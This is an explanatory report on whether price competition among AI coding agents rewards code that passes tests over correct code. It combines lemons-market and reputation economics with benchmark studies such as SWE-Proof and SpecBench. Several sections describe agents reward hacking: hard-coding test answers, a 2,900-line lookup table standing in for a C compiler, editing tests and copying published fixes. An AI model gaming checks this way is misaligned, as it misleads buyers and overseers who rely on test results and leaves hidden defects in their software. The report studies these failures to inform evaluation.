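# Does price competition among coding models reward apparent success over correct work?

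## What buyers of coding models can and cannot see

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others sell access to such models, which companies use to write and repair their own software. A buyer can easily find out what a model costs and what share of a given set of tests it passes, but it is much harder to tell whether its code is correct, complete and easy to maintain. If buyers choose on price and test results alone, sellers may earn as much from code that only appears correct as from correct code.

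### From a request to a proposed change

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a model alone cannot edit a file, run a test or retain information from an earlier session. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies those abilities. It gives the model context and tools, and runs its commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

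Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what typically happens when a developer types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. These steps run in a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. One request can lead to hundreds of commands. The loop stops when the model replies with only a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The developer receives the edited files, which are the proposed change (or patch), and a message saying that the work is done.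 The model generates this message as it does the rest of its text, so the message is not proof that the files are correct.

The harness can affect a model's results considerably. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested one model on the same 169 tasks under two harness settings, with little room for context. The first setting let old command output accumulate until the context was full. The second trimmed old output and intervened when the agent got stuck in a loop. The model completed 43 tasks under the first setting and 72 under the second. The difference almost disappeared when there was plenty of room for context, so buyers should not expect such a large gain everywhere. But companies buy a model in a harness, and a score earned in one harness may not carry over to another.

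### How tests judge code

An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer written beforehand. If every result matches, the code passes. SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks for coding agents, uses such tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) explains that each task pairs a description of a real problem in an open-source project with the developers' fix and the tests that came with it. The agent gets the description and the project's code, and the evaluators then run the tests on its patch.

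A function that takes a number may have millions of possible inputs, and a test suite tries perhaps a dozen. Any program that handles those dozen correctly will pass, even if it is wrong on the rest. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the SWE-bench tests, describes passing as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct.

A tiny example makes this concrete. A shop wants a function that computes postage: $5 plus $2 per kilogram. It has three tests, which say that 1 kg costs $7, 2 kg costs $9 and 5 kg costs $15. An agent submits this:

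```
def postage(kg):
    return {1: 7, 2: 9, 5: 15}.get(kg, 0)
```

The function stores three answers and returns zero for everything else, with no rule for calculating the price. All three tests pass, but the shop will ship a 3 kg parcel for free when it should charge $11.

The three tests that the agent could read while it worked are visible tests. A held-out test, such as a 3 kg test in this example, checks the same specification but stays hidden from the agent. A function that applies the rule passes both kinds of test, but one that stores the answers passes only the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case in a full-size project, where agents had to write a compiler for the C programming language. In one run, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its expected output. It scored 97% on the visible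 tests and 0% on the held-out ones.

Held-out tests are finite too, so they can mislead in both directions. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held out up to ten test cases for each of 154 programming puzzles. Claude Code's guesswork passed both the visible and the held-out tests on three occasions. A few honest solutions failed a held-out test because they ran too slowly or didn't handle an unusual input.

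Faulty work seems to pass the tests more often on real software. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that patches from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set checked by people. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Patches for only 58.2% of the 500 tasks also passed this audit, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed the tests failed it. Some of those may have been acceptable, since the audit treats the developers' fix as correct and a different fix can be harmless. Stricter tests often have this problem too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new SWE-ABS tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to particular behaviour of the developers' patch. After those tests were revised or removed,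 the strengthened suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about one in five. The true rate of hidden defects, meaning faults in work that passed the checks, remains uncertain but is unlikely to be small.

### Three ways to pass and still be wrong

The most ordinary way for wrong code to pass its tests is an honest mistake that no test catches. Say the shop's specification also adds $10 for parcels over 20 kg, but the heaviest test parcel weighs 5 kg. An agent that programs the basic rule and forgets the surcharge passes every test. *Probe to Generate* describes a real case in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The fix concerned the function escape(), but it also affected urlize(), a downstream function that handles web addresses. The developers' tests never ran urlize(), so a patch could leave it broken and still pass.

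A shortcut is different because the code is written to pass the test. Examples are the stored postage table and editing the tests until they pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming, which means passing a check without doing the task it stands for. Some cases are hard to distinguish from honest failure. Gabor and colleagues show a program by Claude Code that worked through small inputs properly and printed 0 for all the larger ones. According to a comment in the code, most of the large test cases probably had the answer 0. One could call that a best effort or an attempt to pass the tests by guessing, and the researchers put it in a category of its own.

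Agents can also pass a benchmark by copying the answer. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents that looked up benchmark answers online, and others that searched a project's version history and found information about the code's later state. Copied code may be correct, but buyers draw the wrong conclusion from it, because their own bugs have no published fix to find. For this reason, most evaluators treat copying as a form of reward hacking. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives an attempt zero if the agent fetched the solution or tampered with the tests.

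The buyer gets the same passing report in all three cases because a test compares only outputs and does not record how the code produced them. A developer who read the postage function would spot the stored table in seconds. Someone would have to remember the specification to notice the missing surcharge, and the copied function would look fine unless somebody read the log of the agent's commands. All of this takes reading time, and Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main form of oversight. The buyer therefore sees apparent success, meaning work that passes the visible checks whether or not it is correct.

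### Prices and scores

Sellers quote prices per token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its newest top model at $8 per million input tokens (text read) and $40 per million output tokens (text written), down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Text that the model has already processed in the same conversation costs $0.20 per million tokens. That discount matters because the harness resends the growing conversation at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at low reasoning effort, such re-reading made up 89.9% of the tokens in runs priced at the list rates of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Output made up only 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill.

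The price per task, meaning the cost of a whole job, can move quite differently from the price per token. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $7.09 per coding task, only about 15% more than Sol's, because Astra used a third of the tokens. Astra also cost about 40% less per task than Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same list price for input and output and the same score on Artificial Analysis's coding index. A buyer comparing price lists would have missed both facts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) notes that users learn the cost of a task only when it is finished, and that they pay even if it fails. Subscribers may never see a price per task.

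A correct patch costs more than the price per task. If an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds at the SWE-Proof rates, each patch that passes the tests costs about $5.90 ($5 ÷ 0.85), and each patch that also survives the audit costs about $8.60 ($5 ÷ 0.582). Buyers can calculate the first figure from their own records, but the second requires an audit that few would run on everything they merge.

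A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a fairly typical procedure. The index covers 322 tasks: 132 code changes, 66 command-line jobs and 124 questions about how existing code works. Each agent attempts every task three times. The company averages the attempts, then the tasks within each group, and weights the three groups equally to produce one headline score, such as the 62 that Astra and Fable 5.1 shared in September. The score soon goes out of date, as the index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, and Artificial Analysis has replaced or regraded all three parts since that September result.

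Some headline scores measure more than the postage tests do. The current index scores code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them, which requires more than passing tests. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the public comparison page, also shows a reward hacking rate for that part of the index, which is the share of attempts that would have passed but scored zero for breaking the integrity rules. A careful buyer can therefore see some gaming before paying. The rate leaves out honest mistakes, which integrity checks are not designed to detect.

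### What a buyer learns, and when

| | What the buyer can know | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Day of purchase | List prices, benchmark scores, cost per task on someone else's tasks, a reward hacking rate for some benchmarks | Cost and pass rate on the buyer's own code |
| After a week | Its own bill, the share of changes that passed its tests, how many its developers accepted or rewrote | Faults on inputs that no test covers |
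| After a year | Bugs that customers reported, outages, how hard the code has been to change | Faults that nobody has triggered yet, and often which model wrote the faulty lines |

Evidence from a week of use is better than any benchmark in one respect, because the tasks are the buyer's own. But it still comes mostly from tests and quick reading, so it misses the errors that they miss. Evidence from a year of use is the best guide to correctness, but it comes late. Fable 5.1 was tied for first in the coding index in September 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 at a lower price. By the time a company has used a model's code for a year, it will probably be choosing among different models. Buyers with demanding tests, or with engineers to spare for careful trials, can judge correctness sooner.

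### The question in two parts

Let *p* be a model's price per task, *v* the share of its work that passes the checks a buyer can see, and *q* the share that is correct. Buyers learn *p* and *v* early, but they learn *q* slowly and perhaps never in full.

Part of the question is whether buyers choose the cheaper of two models with about the same *v* but different *q*, regardless of *q*. This can only happen if such pairs exist. If *q* rises and falls with *v*, a company that chooses by test scores will end up with the more correct model anyway, so not knowing *q* does it little harm.

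The second part of the question is whether that selection changes what sellers build. A seller can spend money to raise *q*, to raise *v* without changing *q*, or to cut *p*. If buyers cannot observe *q*, spending on it may bring in no extra sales, a problem economists know from other markets where sellers know more than buyers. But a seller might still raise *q*, because writing correct code is one reliable way to pass tests, or because its largest customers eventually find out how high *q* is. Buyers could therefore choose on appearances for years without affecting how companies train their models. Records of what buyers switched to and paid for can answer the first part of the question, but the second requires evidence about what sellers train for and choose to release.

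## The economic argument and an experiment that tests it

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of a market in which sellers know more than buyers, with used cars as its example. When someone buys a new car, nobody knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon", in American slang). After some months of driving, the owner has a fair idea, but a buyer who inspects the car still can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore have to sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but owners of good cars would do better to keep theirs. As they hold back, average quality falls and buyers offer less, so the owners of middling cars hold back too.

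Akerlof gives a small model in which the whole market disappears this way. In dollar terms, suppose that cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. If the going price is $1,000, only people who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell. If both sides could see the quality of each car, and buyers had enough money, every car would sell, at an average gain of $500.

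Akerlof observes that buyers in many markets, not just the car market, judge a product by a statistic that describes a whole group of products. A seller who improves one product raises the group's average a little, and the reward goes mostly to the other sellers. A headline score can create such a group. If buyers treat all coding models with a score of 62 as equals, the maker of the one with the fewest hidden defects gets the same price as the maker of an average model with that score.

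### Where coding models fit badly

Unlike the used cars in Akerlof's market, coding models do not all sell at one price. A buyer may not know how correct the work of Claude Fable 5.2 is, but can easily tell it apart from Kimi K3, and the two have different list prices. Good cars leave Akerlof's market because their owners cannot charge more than the owners of lemons. The maker of a more correct model can ask for a higher price, but buyers may not be willing to pay it.

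Sellers may not know the quality either. A model's maker has seen the training data and the internal test results, so in general it knows more than its customers. But the share of correct work depends on each customer's code, specifications and harness, and a seller cannot count a patch that broke something six months later if it never hears about it. Akerlof also considers the case where both sides have the same rough estimate of each car's quality. Trade goes on and the price follows the estimate, so equal ignorance does not drive good products out of the market, but the seller has little reason to improve what neither side can measure.

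In the used-car model, the cars already exist, and their owners only decide whether to sell them. A coding model's quality depends on what its maker chooses to train for and release. The maker also sells the same model to thousands of customers, who come back every day and can compare their experiences, while most people who sell a car never see the buyer again. These differences make a complete collapse of the market unlikely. The more realistic worry is that sellers who spend money on correctness don't earn it back, and so spend less on it.

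### Quality that shows late or never

How serious this is depends on how quickly buyers find out what they bought. In 1970, Phillip Nelson used that difference to separate search goods from experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good, because shoppers can inspect their quality before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, because buyers learn its quality only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Repairs are a typical case. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that customers still worry after the repair is done and paid for, because the expert may have charged for work that was not done or not needed.

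A coding model combines features of search, experience and credence goods. Buyers can inspect its price and score in advance, but if its code omits a surcharge on heavy parcels, they find out only when somebody ships one and checks the bill. Some faults are never discovered. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) mentions code that fails only in edge cases as an example of AI output that looks fine to its user. Whether correctness is an experience good or a credence good depends on the buyer, since a company with good logs and demanding customers will discover faults that a small firm never does.

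### Paying for the part that shows

Hidden quality also affects how people divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure only part of a job. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills that the tests cover. A factory that pays by the piece has the same difficulty if it can count the pieces but cannot easily judge their quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention an early case of reward hacking, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to statewide tests in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

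In their model, the worker has limited attention, and higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the rest of the job, the weaker the reward for the measured part should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the measurements are accurate.

Buyers are like an employer, the model's maker is like a worker, and the headline score is like the measured part of the job. But buyers are in a weaker position than an employer such as a school district, which can decide to stop paying for test scores. Thousands of separate companies cannot agree to ignore a benchmark, and each has a sensible reason to prefer the higher score when it knows nothing else.

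The conclusion also depends on the easiest way to raise the measured score. If teaching the subject were the easiest way to raise test scores, rewarding the scores would do no harm. Similarly, training for correct code may be the cheapest way to raise a model's score on some kinds of task and not on others, and we cannot tell from the economic theory which kind is more common.

### Two models with the same score

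Some invented numbers show what a buyer can lose. Model A costs $1 per task and model B costs $2. Both pass the visible tests on 95% of tasks, but only 60% of A's work is correct, compared with 85% of B's. Suppose that all correct work passes the tests and that each hidden defect eventually costs the buyer $10 in repairs or lost sales.

| Per 100 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $100 | $200 |
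| Fail the visible tests | 5 | 5 |
| Pass with a hidden defect | 35 | 10 |
| Correct | 60 | 85 |
| Cost of hidden defects | $350 | $100 |
| Total cost | $450 | $300 |

The true cost is $4.50 per task for A and $3 for B. The visible failures don't affect the comparison, since both models have the same number. The gap is wider per correct change, at $7.50 for A ($450 ÷ 60) and about $3.53 for B ($300 ÷ 85). A buyer who sees only the price and the score chooses A, because it appears to be as good as B at half the price.

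Whether A or B is the better buy depends on what a hidden defect costs. If it costs *D* dollars, A's true cost is 1 + 0.35*D* and B's is 2 + 0.10*D*, which are equal when *D* is $4. A is the better buy when *D* is lower, as in a script that somebody runs once and throws away, and B is better when *D* is higher, as it might be in a billing system. So buyers' preference for cheap models does not by itself show that they are making a mistake, because that also depends on what defects cost them.

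If a defect costs $10, a fully informed buyer would pay up to $3.50 per task for B before switching to A. An uninformed buyer would pay no more than A's price, which is $2.50 lower. B's maker can therefore charge at most $2.50 extra per task for better work, and nothing extra if buyers cannot see that the work is better.

Testing the models also costs money. Choosing B instead of A saves $1.50 per task. A company with 100,000 tasks a year would save $150,000, enough to pay for a careful trial of both models. A company with 500 tasks would save $750, and the trial could easily cost more than that in engineering time. Large buyers are therefore the most likely to run their own tests, and small buyers may benefit if sellers improve a model for everyone to keep the large ones.

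### What reputation can do

The buyer in this example never learns anything. Real buyers return, and a seller that wants next year's orders has a reason to do good work even when nobody can check it today. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that reason is strong enough. Their assumptions strongly favor reputation, since a cheated customer immediately tells all the others, who never again trust that seller for high quality. Even so, they found that the seller will cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work. Honest work then brings no profit, so the seller loses nothing by driving customers away and makes a quick gain by selling bad work as good. To keep sellers honest, customers have to pay more than good work costs, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

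Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of the model in a better-known article of 1983, worked out how much extra. Let *p* be the price, *cH* the seller's cost of good work and *cL* its cost of bad work. A seller who cheats earns *p* − *cL* once and then has to leave the market. A seller who stays honest earns *p* − *cH* now and in every later period. If *r* is the discount rate per period, this stream of profits is worth (*p* − *cH*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today. Honesty pays if

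(*p* − *cH*)(1 + *r*)/*r* ≥ *p* − *cL*

and a little algebra reduces this to

*p* − *cH* ≥ *r*(*cH* − *cL*).

The left side is the margin on good work. The right side is the saving from bad work, multiplied by the discount rate over the time buyers need to discover that the work is bad.

Say good work costs $2 per task, bad work costs $1, and *r* is 20%. The price must be at least $2.20 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, the honest seller makes $0.20 per period, a stream of profits worth $1.20 today, and the cheat makes $1.20 once ($2.20 − $1). If competition pushes the price down to $2.10, the honest seller's profits are worth only $0.60 today, while cheating brings in $1.10. Model B in the earlier example sold for $2. If it also cost $2 to run, its maker would earn nothing from honesty and could gain by quietly serving work of A's quality under B's name.

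The longer buyers take to discover bad work, the higher the price needed to keep sellers honest. Suppose the 20% is a yearly rate. If buyers take three years to find out instead of one, *r* comes to about 73%, and the minimum price rises from $2.20 to $2.73. Shapiro also considers the case in which buyers may not notice bad work in any given period. If they have only a one in four chance of noticing it each year, the effective *r* is four times as high, 80%, and the minimum price is $2.80. If nobody ever finds out, no price is high enough. Reputation can therefore protect buyers of experience goods fairly well, but it does much less for buyers of credence goods.

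The condition concerns the margin, so a lower price is not necessarily a bad sign. If better chips halve both costs, to $1 and $0.50, a price of $1.10 satisfies the condition. A price cut that passes on such savings does not weaken sellers' incentive to be honest unless it also reduces the margin. Buyers cannot tell from a price list whether it does.

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know what everything costs to make, so buyers can judge quality from the price. They would take any price under $2.20 as a sign of poor quality and refuse to pay more than poor work is worth. A seller that undercuts the honest price therefore loses the customers who want good work, which is the reverse of what happened with models A and B. Customers who buy at the low price aren't fooled, because they expect low quality and pay accordingly.

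Buyers of coding models are seldom so well informed, and a low price doesn't always mean bad work. In Shapiro's model, a new firm must sell good work at the price of bad work until it earns a reputation, so its low price may be an investment in that reputation. Klein and Leffler suggest that buyers who are unsure about a firm's costs can look instead for large expenses it could not recover if its customers left, such as advertising or an extravagant shop. Training a leading model is probably such an expense. It gives the seller something to lose, but buyers can learn little from it about any particular release.

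The rapid replacement of models is another difficulty. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep a seller honest in a known final period, since there are no later sales to protect. A coding model may be on the market for only a few months, so its maker will care about hidden defects only if customers also hold them against the next model. In Akerlof's account, brand names give unhappy customers a way to retaliate, because a firm that puts an old name on a new product puts that name at risk. Software customers can retaliate this way only if they notice the defect and remember which company's model wrote the code.

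Better visible tests can also help, because they raise the quality of the worst work that a seller can pass off as good, which makes cheating more expensive. If bad work has to pass a stricter check and so costs $1.50 instead of $1, the honest price falls from $2.20 to $2.10. Shapiro gets the same effect from a legal minimum standard, though it does some harm to customers who would have been happy with something worse and cheaper.

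### Disclosure, warranties and certificates

A seller with a good product could prove that it is good. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if the proof is cheap and buyers can rely on it, the best seller publishes its quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse, so the second best publishes too, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. In the example, B's maker would publish its 85%, and buyers would become suspicious of A.

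*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from other industries and finds that sellers often publish favourable information and withhold the rest. Compulsory disclosure has a mixed record. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, they became cleaner and customers moved to those with better grades. Public report cards on health care also changed what patients chose, but they gave providers a reason to choose which patients they took. Sellers of coding models can likewise choose benchmarks on which their models do well.

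A warranty moves the cost of a defect to the seller. If both makers in the example had to pay $10 for every hidden defect, A's maker would have to add $3.50 to its price and B's only $1. The prices would become $4.50 and $3, and a buyer could choose correctly on price alone. No other remedy does as much with so little information, but such a contract is hard to write. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year but that the customer expects to last for ten. Klein and Leffler add that it is expensive to specify what the seller promised and to go to court over it. With software, the two sides would also have to agree whether a fault came from the model, a vague request or somebody's later edit. A buyer with full cover also has less reason to review the code.

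Outside certification avoids the problem of sellers grading themselves. Akerlof mentions licences for doctors and barbers, and university degrees. But a certificate helps only if buyers understand it, as Zhang and colleagues show in a model where two competing AI companies can each offer a reliable system or a less reliable one. The reliable system costs more and runs more slowly. All users notice the delay, but only some understand the certificate of reliability. Suppose the extra reliability is worth $3 to a user and the delay costs $1. If 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees a gain of $0.90 and a loss of $1, so the reliable system looks $0.10 worse. If 80% understand it, the reliable system looks $1.40 better.

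Zhang and colleagues find that, for some costs of building the reliable system, both companies offer the unreliable one, although users and companies together would be better off if one company offered the reliable one. Making companies liable for errors makes this outcome less likely, even when users understand nothing. The result is purely theoretical. The model's certificate is always truthful, so the result concerns only users' comprehension, and a benchmark that sellers can game would presumably do worse.

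### Four conditions

The claim that price competition rewards apparent success over correct work needs four things to be true together:

1. Models with the same visible score differ in how much of their work is correct.
2. Buyers respond to price and to the visible score.
3. Apparent success is cheaper to produce than correct work.
4. Neither reputation nor buyers' own testing corrects the choice.

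The first two are enough to make a buyer pick A when B would be cheaper in the end, if defects are expensive and nothing corrects the mistake. Only the third gives a seller a reason to build more models like A. Without it, sellers trying to raise the score would produce correct code anyway.

The fourth condition is a matter of degree. A customer who discovers hidden defects after two years has already paid for two years of defective code, but may then leave and warn others. The claim could hold for small buyers but not for large ones that can afford trials, or for code that nobody looks at again but not for code that fails visibly.

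### An experiment with hidden lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested the buyers' side of the argument on 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth a little real money. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons 15%.

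The experiment had a three-by-two design. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and people saw either only the systems' names or an accuracy label for each system as well. All the good systems had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons, because they did well in tests despite doing badly in real use. Each of the six combinations had 50 participants. As a benchmark, another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure, meaning they also saw a second label, for data quality, that revealed every lemon.

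The accuracy label represents a headline score, and some lemons have the same score as the good systems. A careful buyer can still learn a lot from the label. The table gives the chance of a correct answer implied by these numbers. The researchers expected people who answered for themselves to be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among ten systems | Delegating at random | Delegating to a system with a high accuracy label |
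|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, delegation is worthwhile only if people have the label. With nine, three of the four systems with a high label are lemons, so people should answer for themselves even with the label.

People without labels adjusted far too little to the number of lemons. They delegated somewhat less when there were more, but they overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not get noticeably better, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. This bears on the fourth condition, because these buyers got quick and honest feedback and still did not learn what kind of market they were in. But the researchers replaced all ten systems after each decision, so, unlike customers of a named model, these buyers could not learn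 which system to trust.

Showing accuracy alone did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they picked fewer lemons in all three markets. They earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one more correct answer in ten. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. An imperfect score was therefore much better than none until bad systems outnumbered good ones among the high scorers. For coding models, this suggests that how many of the top benchmark scorers have many hidden defects matters much more than whether a few do.

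Buyers in Akerlof's model would have left the worst market, but many participants in the experiment kept delegating and lost money, with or without accuracy labels. If software buyers behave similarly, we shouldn't expect poor quality to reduce sales.

Under full disclosure, people nearly always avoided the lemons and earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than those who saw no labels. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues put the average loss at 147 coins per person, close to a fifth of what full delegation would have earned. They suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust were the reasons, but they did not test any of these. The group was small and saw only the market with nine lemons. Still, the finding makes buyers' choices harder to interpret, since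 a good model can lose business even when everybody can see that it is good.

The experiment had no coding tasks, and most participants had little experience with their tasks. A professional developer can read a patch before accepting it, but the participants could not check a verdict on a hotel review in the same way. More importantly for price competition, all ten systems had the same price, so nobody had to choose between a cheap system and a reliable one. The systems were also fixed in advance, so no seller could lower its costs, raise its accuracy label without improving anything, or withdraw a good but unprofitable product. The third condition depends on these responses by sellers.

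## Thirty programming tasks where every model passes the visible tests

The first of the four conditions is that models with the same visible score differ in how much of their work is correct. SpecBench is a good test of this because nearly all the agents Zhao and colleagues ran on it did very well on the visible tests, so any difference between them has to appear in the held-out tests.

### One feature at a time

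In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent must write a whole program from scratch. The smallest program is a parser for JSON, a common data format, and takes about 1,500 lines of code. The largest is an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. Others include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a C compiler.

The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features, as a real user of the program would. Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to require nothing beyond the specification, so an agent that implements the specification correctly should pass both sets.

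The SQL database task shows how an agent can pass one set and fail the other. SQL is a language for querying databases. JOIN matches up the rows of two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Agents often write a separate piece of code for each command, and each piece passes its own visible test. A held-out test might then run a query like this one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

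```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The query fails because departments.name comes from the JOIN, and the code for GROUP BY can't find columns from a JOIN. For the query to work, the agent needed to build one shared record of tables and columns that all the commands could use, but it could pass every single-feature test without one.

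Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests, so its gap was 65 percentage points.

The gap can mislead when visible scores differ. A program that does nothing fails every test, so its gap is zero. On the C compiler task, one attempt scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, a gap of 10 points. A much better compiler scored 97.8% and 83.3%, a gap of 14.5 points. When visible scores are about equal, as they mostly are in SpecBench, a larger gap means a worse program.

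### Weaker models have larger gaps

The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with several other models. They made about 2,000 runs in total. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models scored substantially worse than the stronger ones on the held-out tests. So pairs like models A and B in the earlier example do exist, at least as far as quality goes.

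The gap also grows with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues report that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of results exceed, rises 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, which implies a difference of about 50 points between the two.

This trend is a poor guide to any particular job. Its R² is 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and a kernel differs from a JSON parser in many ways besides length. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise. The SQL database has only 11 held-out tests, so one more failure adds about nine points to its gap. The trend also describes bad results, and the typical gap may grow more slowly with code size.

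### More attempts don't close the gap

The agents in SpecBench get many attempts at each task. A search program has the agent write a version, scores it on the visible tests and prompts the agent to improve it. The researchers compared three such programs. AIDE, which some of them had helped develop, builds a tree of drafts and repairs. Ralph-loop repeatedly revises a single version, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. The choice of program affected the gap less than the choice of model did.

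*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports a similar result. It rescored 30 runs on hidden tests from programming contests and found that the problem being solved predicted overfitting better than the search program used.

In SpecBench, the gap did not disappear as the agent kept working. Keeping the best version sometimes prevented a large increase, but the gap stayed above zero. More attempts give an agent more chances to repair its program but also to find a shortcut, and the search program has access only to the visible score. On the C compiler task, AIDE replaced the genuine compiler that scored 53% and 43% with the 2,900-line lookup table, which had a higher visible score but failed every held-out test. A buyer who compared the two on visible tests alone would also have chosen the lookup table.

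An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100.

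The earlier study also suggests caution about ranking models. On the graphics-chip tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of visible gains without real ones (70.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest (84.0%). On ten algorithm problems the order reversed, with Claude at 33.3% and GPT at 55.7%, though the margins of error were wide.

### Inability or gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it looks like ordinary inability. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs had features that did not work together, or mishandled unusual cases. Models with lower SWE-bench scores produced fewer genuine solutions and more disconnected features.

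One of their experiments helps to separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. If agents could build connected features but had no reason to, the extra tests should have closed the gap on every task. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, and 9 points is roughly the weight of a single held-out test. The gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, apparently because the agents could not satisfy so many demands on the same code at once. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests therefore help when the agent is capable of the work, and may not help otherwise.

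*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents struggle to write large programs. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from the documentation and a working copy. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

A gap can also arise without gaming or a weak model. The better compiler mentioned above is Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines of code that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under constant human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench. They developed it using a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, all of which it passes. Most of its held-out failures came from accepting invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so neither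 the model nor its supervisors had a test that would reveal the omission.

Agents often fail to notice such faults themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages and write their own tests. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. Within the same stages of the same tasks, work that passed the agent's own test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed it. The agents' own tests were therefore almost useless as a sign of correct work, which fits honest mistakes better than deception.

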